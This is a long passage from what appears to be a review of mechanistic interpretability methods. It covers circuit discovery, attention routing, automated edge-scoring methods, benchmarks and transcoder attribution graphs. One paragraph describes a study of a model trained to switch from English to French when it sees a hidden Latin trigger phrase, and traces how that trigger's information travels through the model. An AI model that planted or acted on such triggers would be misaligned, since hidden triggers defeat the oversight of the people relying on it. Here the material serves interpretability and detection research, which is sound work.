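| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Final "to" | Varies, often "Mary" | Usually "Mary", when the name movers are missing | Output |

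The first step is to detect that "John" has occurred twice. Duplicate token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads do it in two steps. First, a previous token head records at "went" that the word before it was "John". Then an induction head at the second "John" matches this record and attends to "went". Induction heads usually help continue a repeated phrase, but here their output points to the earlier name.

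S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring this information to the final "to". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues changed what the four S-inhibition heads sent to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The signal to avoid "John" has two parts. One identifies the name, and the other identifies where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both were different. The logit differences in favour of "Mary" were as follows:

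| Name in the signal | Position of "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more than the name itself. Pointing to the wrong position made the model prefer "John", while using the wrong name only weakened its preference for "Mary". The position appears to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John" had no effect.

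The duplicate token and induction heads supply this position. Changing the position in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name itself from the second "John", which they attend to.

The last two types of head complicate the algorithm. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so reduce the loss from its mistakes during training. The eight backup name movers take over when the researchers ablate the name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two focus on "John". Ablating the name movers also made the negative name movers lower the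 score of "Mary" by less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

The circuit contains no MLPs, although the model failed at the task when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer. They also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Finding what makes a head look where it does

Path patching can show that one head affects another's queries, but not which part of the first head's output does so. Attention-causal communication (ACC) is meant to identify that part. It builds on *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which reported evidence that heads in GPT-2 influence each other through signals that occupy only a few directions of the residual stream.

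Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present an improved version called ACC++. It starts from the score that a head gives to a pair of positions. Combining the query and key matrices into one matrix, Ω, and applying a singular value decomposition splits the score into a sum:

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

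Each term pairs a direction *u* at the destination with a direction *v* at the source, and σ is the strength of the pair. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. To explain why head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Mary", for example, the method would:

1. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split each output further into its parts along the head's 64 query-side directions. Each part is a candidate signal, which gives about 7,500 candidates for a head in layer 9.
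3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight on "Mary".
4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest contributor, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.

The method does the same on the key side, then moves to the heads that supplied the signals and repeats the process. For the name task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get under uniform attention, or about 0.18 at the 14th token of the example. The method measures contributions after the softmax because a signal that raises every position's score equally does not change where the head attends. The original ACC used a linear approximation, which included irrelevant components.

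For the name task, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a newer Google model. Most signals used a single direction. Removing some of these signals changed the models' performance on the task much more than removing random signals did, so the removed signals affect answers as well as attention.

The researchers had a language model describe each signal based on texts that strongly activated it. By their test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to fit those texts significantly better than random ones, and another language model judges the fit.

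ACC++ needs only one run of the model per prompt, so Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across many prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups by which name came first. Head 9.9 moved the right name in both groups but received very different signals. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked the indirect object, "Kelly", as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 matched on this feature. When the indirect object came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

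The mark on "Kelly" is task-specific information, and it helps determine where head 9.9 attends. Wang and colleagues had expected the keys at the indirect object to contain little such information, so they focused on the name movers' queries. They also averaged over both name orders, which would hide the difference.

ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and the size of its graph depends on the chosen threshold. It also traces connections into heads only through queries and keys. In the name circuit, the position of the first "John" reaches the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values, so a trace through queries and keys alone could miss that step.

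### How a traced route can mislead

Attention weights are easy to read off, but a high weight does not establish a route, because the attention may not affect the answer. Khan and colleagues compared attention from markers to names with the damage from intervening. The rank correlation was 0.73 across layers but 0.01 across individual heads, so the heads that attended most to the names were no more likely to matter. Attention weights also don't show what information a head moves. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the most important information they pick up there is the position of the first.

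If attention between two positions is blocked, information can still travel through a third. In "Beats Music is owned by", one head might copy information about the company to "owned" in an early layer, and another might later move it to "by". Blocking attention from "by" to the subject would miss this route. Blocking attention from "by" to "owned" would cut off the subject information stored there, which would then look like information about the relation. The knockout results for factual recall therefore describe only direct transfers to the last position.

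Blocking attention may also have little effect because the information has already moved in earlier layers. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Patching showed that information from the phrase gathered at the last position in layers 3–7. Blocking attention to the phrase only after layer 7 should therefore have little effect, even though the switch depends on the phrase.

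That route was also too spread out to describe as a short chain of heads. No head in the early layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Restoring attention in layer 17 recovered 22%. Preliminary attempts to remove the effect by zeroing that layer's attention had too little success to establish the layer's role, so Kulumba and colleagues leave it open.

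Knockout also leaves some routes open in hybrid models. *Sightline* (2026) notes that these models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which move information between positions too.

Finally, researchers block windows of layers because neighbouring layers may be redundant, but this makes it hard to tell which layers in a window caused a large drop. In the fine-tuned version of Laya, blocking layers 14–17 reduced the name shortcut to 16.2%, and blocking layers 16–19 reduced it to 15.0%. The model might read the name mainly in layers 16 and 17, which both windows include, or it might need several reads spread across layers 14–19. Restoring the markers' clean values at layer 16 or later undid the effect of the swapped names, which suggests that the model had done most of the reading by then.

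## Searching for a whole circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by hand, deciding after each experiment which heads to test next. Few researchers have the time to repeat that for every behaviour and model. Automatic methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. The residual stream gives each component edges to the components in all later layers, with separate edges into a head's queries, keys and values.

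By this count, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Any subset of them could be a circuit, and the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits. That is too many to test, so a search must rank or prune edges to look for a small set that preserves the behaviour.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the search for a circuit into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons. Third, they patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't depend on. The methods below automate only the third step, and someone still has to work out what each remaining component does.

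### Scoring a circuit

Researchers score a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full model when everything outside it is ablated. The normalized version compares the circuit with two reference points, the full model and an "empty circuit" in which every edge is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

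Here *m* is usually the logit difference. If it is 3.6 for the full model, 0.4 for the empty circuit and 2.8 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is (2.8 − 0.4) / (3.6 − 0.4), or 0.75. Dividing 2.8 by 3.6 would give 0.78 because it would include the 0.4 that remains even with an empty circuit.

A score of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference. The score can exceed 1. For example, a circuit for the name task that left out the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary", could favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. A high score does not establish that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses, which requires other tests.

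### ACDC: testing edges one by one

Conmy and colleagues' method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the whole graph and prunes it from the output backward:

1. Take the component nearest the output.
2. Replace the value on one of its incoming edges with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the pruned model's predictions move from the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.
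4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component back.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" reports testing ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described.

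The search takes a lot of computation, mainly because it runs the model separately for every edge. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the search soon becomes impractical as models get larger.

The circuit ACDC finds also depends on how the search is set up. A higher threshold removes more edges. In one experiment, testing the edges in a different order changed the circuit. This can happen when either of two edges is enough to preserve the answer, because ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC recovered the correct circuit at every threshold when it used zeros as replacement values, but did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts.

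### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid testing each edge by estimating what the test would show. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, then gives the gradient, which is how quickly the measure changes as each internal value changes. The score for an edge from component *u* to component *v* is:

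$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_v m$$

The first factor is the change in *u*'s output between the two prompts, and the second is the gradient of the measure at *v*'s input. Suppose the output has only two numbers, the change is (0.5, −0.2), and the gradient is (4, 1). EAP then predicts that the measure will change by 0.5 × 4 + (−0.2) × 1 = 1.8 logits.

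If patching the edge actually changes the logit difference by 2.8, the prediction is off by 1.0 because of curvature. EAP uses the gradient at the clean value as the slope all the way to the corrupted value.

After scoring the edges, researchers keep those with the largest absolute scores. They can choose the number of edges directly or use a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes.

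EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The important edges can still rank near the top despite large errors in individual scores. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the handmade circuits are imperfect, so this comparison does not show which method is closer to the model's real mechanism. They suggest using EAP to remove most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

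EAP also fails when the gradient is zero. KL divergence, the measure ACDC uses, is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of 0. Researchers using EAP therefore need another measure, such as the logit difference.

### EAP-IG: sampling the slope along the way

EAP-IG adds integrated gradients to EAP to make its circuits more faithful, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted runs. In the example above, suppose the first number in the gradient rises steadily from 4 to 8 between the two runs, while the second stays at 1. The average gradient is then (6, 1), and the predicted change is 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, which matches the true change.

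One version of EAP-IG moves the model's input from clean to corrupted in steps. With the usual five steps, this takes roughly five runs. The other version moves the internal activations and must do so separately for each layer, so a 32-layer model takes roughly 160 runs.

EAP and EAP-IG both estimate the effect of ablating one edge at a time, so they can miss redundant edges. If two edges can replace each other, both would score low even with perfect estimates, and the search could drop both.

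### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning treats the choice of edges as a training problem. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask *w* between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values:

$$\text{edge value} = w \cdot \text{clean} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{corrupted}$$

Training adjusts all the masks together, rewarding predictions that match the full model's and penalising open masks. An edge therefore remains only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

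Because the masks change together, training can detect that two edges are redundant and that at least one must stay. But the penalty favors removing the other, so a learned circuit may still omit backup components. The circuit's size depends on the strength of the penalty, and rounding the masks can change how the circuit behaves. Learning masks also takes a lot of computing resources. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested a related method, uniform gradient sampling, and found that it needed an unmanageable amount of memory as models grew.

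### Keeping positions separate

Most automatic searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so they keep or remove it at all positions together. This loses much of the routing information in circuits such as the one for names, where the induction heads matter at the second "John" and the name movers matter at the final "to".

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that result from summing an edge's scores across positions. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is 0 and the search discards an important edge. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

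They measured both errors in EAP's rankings for the name task in GPT-2 small. Allowing positive and negative scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking edges by their total effect instead of their largest effect at any one position changed 17.5%. When they changed only the sample of prompts, the differences were 3.9% and 3.6%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which ordinary EAP does not have. For example, to score the value that a head at "to" reads from "Mary", PEAP replaces only that value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at "to", and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. It does the same for queries and keys.

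Averaging scores by position across prompts only works if each position plays the same role in every prompt. "War" is one token but "Black Plague" is more than one, which shifts everything after it. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and combine the scores within each span. A language model can write the labels, though in their tests only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so reliably enough, while GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not. Telling Claude which tokens most affected the output of the model being studied improved the results to about the level achieved with human-written labels.

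On the year-completion task, the position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The method also worked on biased answers from Llama-3-8B. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor, but a stereotype may lead the model to choose the nurse. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which the model made this kind of error, so they found a circuit for the failures but did not test whether it could predict them. The method also requires spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which rules out much ordinary text.

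### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares search methods on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and left out some combinations of model and task, including those where the model could not do the task.

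Since any single circuit size would favour some methods, each method has to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. MIB then calculates two scores, where *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share *k* of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, and 0 is best. Leaving out the negative name movers could improve CPR but worsen CMD. CMD is more relevant for predicting failures, because the circuit needs to include components that push the model towards a wrong answer.

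Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the name task with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true edges highest. The last column of the table shows this result as an AUROC, and the other columns show CMD. "Exact patching" ablates each edge separately and measures the effect, without ACDC's cumulative pruning.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
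|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input version of EAP-IG performs best on average, though its lead on CMD is small. Its CMD averages 0.07 across all 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for the activation version. Plain EAP did better than either version of EAP-IG on the harder science questions. These are the baseline results from 2025, and the benchmark has a public leaderboard for newer methods.

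Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, given that EAP only approximates it. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Like EAP, it also has the weakness of testing edges separately. Methods that selected whole components did worse than those that selected edges, because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges.

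The scores give little information about circuits small enough for a person to study. Both integrals run over the share of edges, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges account for 80% of the total. ACDC's 68-edge circuit contained about 0.2% of the model's edges. The evaluation also favours searches that use values from matched prompts, because it uses such values to ablate everything outside the circuit.

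### Whether circuits carry over to other models

Recent studies suggest that similar kinds of mechanism recur across models, but in different places. Researchers may therefore have to repeat the search for a circuit in each new model.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared how concentrated circuits are in two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each attention head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. In three models from each family, he ablated heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80%. The tasks were identifying names, continuing repeated random sequences, and recalling facts. He tested recall both on the facts each model knew and on the facts all three models in its family knew.

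| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture matters more than size. The results show that larger models don't always have more diffuse circuits, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. He acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, which needs one ablation for facts according to the table and eight according to the text.

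The counts may not be comparable either. Venkatesh describes the ablation as zeroing values, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B each set of values serves six of a layer's 12 heads, so one ablation there could disable much more than one in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer, where damage might disrupt all later computation. The control for names was a random head in a middle layer, so it does not rule out this general disruption.

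Concentration also doesn't show whether another model has the same circuit. For names, the most important head was in layers 8, 12 and 16 of the three Pythia models, respectively, and in layers 23, 0 and 0 of the Qwen models.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, address transfer more directly. They asked six models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six were at least 98% accurate. The researchers then corrupted the prompts by swapping the two numbers, restored one head at a time, and measured how much of the answer each head recovered.

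| Model | Top head | Recovery | Next head's recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.371 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.332 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.217 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 0.232 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle or late layer appeared to create the signal for "greater than". When the researchers projected the residual stream onto its two main directions of variation, prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" were mixed together before that layer and separated after it. In Llama and Gemma, the two groups of prompts began to separate before the top head's layer, so that head seemed to amplify an existing signal.

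Bhardia and colleagues infer that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The recovery scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's. The projections are better evidence of a difference, though the signal could also be present in the Qwen models' earlier layers, in a direction the two-dimensional plots omit.

Models that differ only in their random seed can use different layers for the same task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one version, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers cut it only to 83%. In another, removing four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the heads in the same four first-layer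 positions from this second version cut its accuracy to 25%, so the two circuits overlapped in function, although the second used layers that the first did not need.

In each larger model he tested, Xu also found three to six heads that continue repeated sequences. In a GPT-2-style model, the same five heads still met his criterion for this role after training switched from one text collection to another. Both collections were English web text and the second phase was short, so more extensive retraining could still change the circuit.

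## Building attribution graphs from interpretable features

Searches over heads and MLPs return units that are too large to explain much. Each MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, the individual numbers between its two matrix multiplications, and an edge from that MLP to a later head carries their combined output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large components also play many unrelated roles in different texts. What an MLP does for one task is therefore a poor guide to what it does for another.

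Many single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, which are directions in the model's internal values. Each feature is active on few tokens and often matches something a person can name, such as Texas.

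An attribution graph shows how features and tokens contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates them for open-weight models.

### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it computes through a few active features. Each feature *i* has a vector *r* that it reads with and a vector *w* that it writes:

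$$f_i = \text{JumpReLU}(r_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i + b$$

JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, so most features are inactive on any given token. Training penalises both errors in the output and active features.

Sparse autoencoders, a more common tool for finding features, only reconstruct a vector that the model has already computed. To work out how one autoencoder feature affects another in a later layer, a researcher still has to trace the effect through all the neurons in between. Transcoder features replace those neurons, so the effect of one feature on the next is a simple product.

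A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$\text{MLP}_\ell \approx \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i f_i^{(k)}\, w_i^{(k \to \ell)}$$

The cross-layer version shortens the graph when several layers amplify the same concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

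The substitutes are far from perfect. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and an error of about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with every MLP replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easy text.

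### From a prompt to a graph

The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A model could answer "Austin" from a memorised association with Dallas, or it could first retrieve Texas and then its capital. The difference matters for predicting failures because a model that retrieves the state first should give a wrong capital whenever it gets the state wrong.

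With the transcoders trained, building the graph takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the factors by which its normalisation steps rescale the stream.
2. Swap in the transcoders, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their saved values.
3. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. These differences become error nodes.
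4. Calculate how much each token, active feature and error node contributes to each later feature and to the scores of the likely next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After step 3, the substitute's output is identical to the original model's on this prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that both compute the answer in the same way.

Freezing makes step 4 possible. With the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, every path between two features is linear, and the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the two simplest routes contribute:

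$$\text{same position: } f_s\,(r_t \cdot w_s), \qquad \text{through one head: } f_s\, a_{ij}\,(r_t \cdot W_O W_V w_s)$$

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5, a head at the final "is" gives "Dallas" 0.6 of its attention, and the last factor is 0.5. The contribution to a "Texas" feature at "is" is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. With another 0.7 from everything else, the "Texas" feature receives 2.2 and becomes active if its threshold is lower. An edge in the graph sums the contributions from all such routes that do not pass through another feature.

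Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. Writing *N* for the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

If "Dallas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. On one prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

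Researchers then have to group the remaining features, because transcoders often split a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features are also hard to label from a single prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2 2B that appeared to respond to "is" in the Dallas sentence. In other sentences it also responded to "the" and "as", and all these words had in common was that "capital" came next.

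The grouped graphs support the two-step account of the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's graph had 1,182 features, and Birardi and Paulo's software placed 458 of them in eight groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)". A public version that people had annotated by hand used only 21 features. About 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran through those 21, compared with 53% for the 458. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph, so work that needs graphs for many prompts, such as training classifiers to detect errors, has to be largely automatic.

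### What the graph can leave out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the letters scrambled and randomly capitalised. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike ordinary text. Graphs are likely to be least complete on unusual inputs, which would also hinder attempts to predict failures on them.

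An attribution graph contains only active features, but inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to work out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

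A graph also covers only the output that the researcher traces back from. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces back from a probe's score instead of the next token's score. In one of its examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and a model might continue the report with the harmless word "removed". A graph traced back from "removed" may leave out how the model recognised the toxicity.

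In Gemma-2 2B, ablating features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and lowered the score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where ablating the probe's own features changed the next token on 25% of prompts.

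### Testing a graph by intervention

The graph describes a substitute model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by suppressing or amplifying a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the size stayed about right and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have ended in 2, like 6 + 6.

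Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good for the next layer but much worse many layers later. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues used fairly coarse tests. They usually changed several features at once, looked only at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where it was largest.

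Birardi and Paulo ran a larger test on Gemma-2 2B, with 44,596 interventions. They suppressed the features for one fact, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's continuation included the new answer. For example, they tried to make a prompt about a city in another state produce "Austin". They compared their groups with random features from the same layers and with the features that had the most influence in the graph:

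| Facts | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters of pictures | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly identify features that affect the answer. The result is weaker evidence for the two-step route, because each success is the best of seven combinations of groups, at a strength also chosen by search. Some combinations amplify the answer's own features, which could make the model output "Austin" without involving Texas.

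### Why a head looked there

The method's main gap in explaining routing comes from freezing the attention weights. A contribution that passes through a head is multiplied by the attention weight *a*, which the method treats as fixed. The graph therefore shows what a head carried from one position to another, but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so they could not detect effects that work by changing where a head attends. Birardi and Paulo let attention change in theirs.

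For some prompts, this omits everything of interest. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. In the graph, the answer came from a feature for text that follows "(B)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found by hand three features active on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They could only conjecture how those features drew attention to B.

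They proposed a solution that Kamath and colleagues later put into practice in their study of "Aunt Sally". If the stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's query-key score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, f_n\, (W_Q w_m)\cdot(W_K w_n) + \text{terms involving errors}$$

Here *m* runs over the features at the attending position and *n* over those at the position it might attend to. Suppose a feature for "Aunt" and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles together add 3 to the score for "Sally". Because of the softmax, this multiplies the attention on "Sally" by about 20 relative to every word whose score stays the same.

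This adds the missing half of the explanation for routing. It also suggests more precise experiments. For example, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunts-and-uncles feature from the keys alone, which changed only where the heads attended and left the name available for copying.

The number of feature pairs is a practical problem. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also direct attention together, in which case the pairs for any one head could be misleading. The method still depends on trained features, whereas Franco and colleagues derive their signals from a head's own weights.

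### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

A substitute that matches every MLP output could still compute those outputs differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which first appeared as a forum post in February 2026, argues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to do this. If this is right, a graph could show a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" when the model actually uses "Texas" as an intermediate step.

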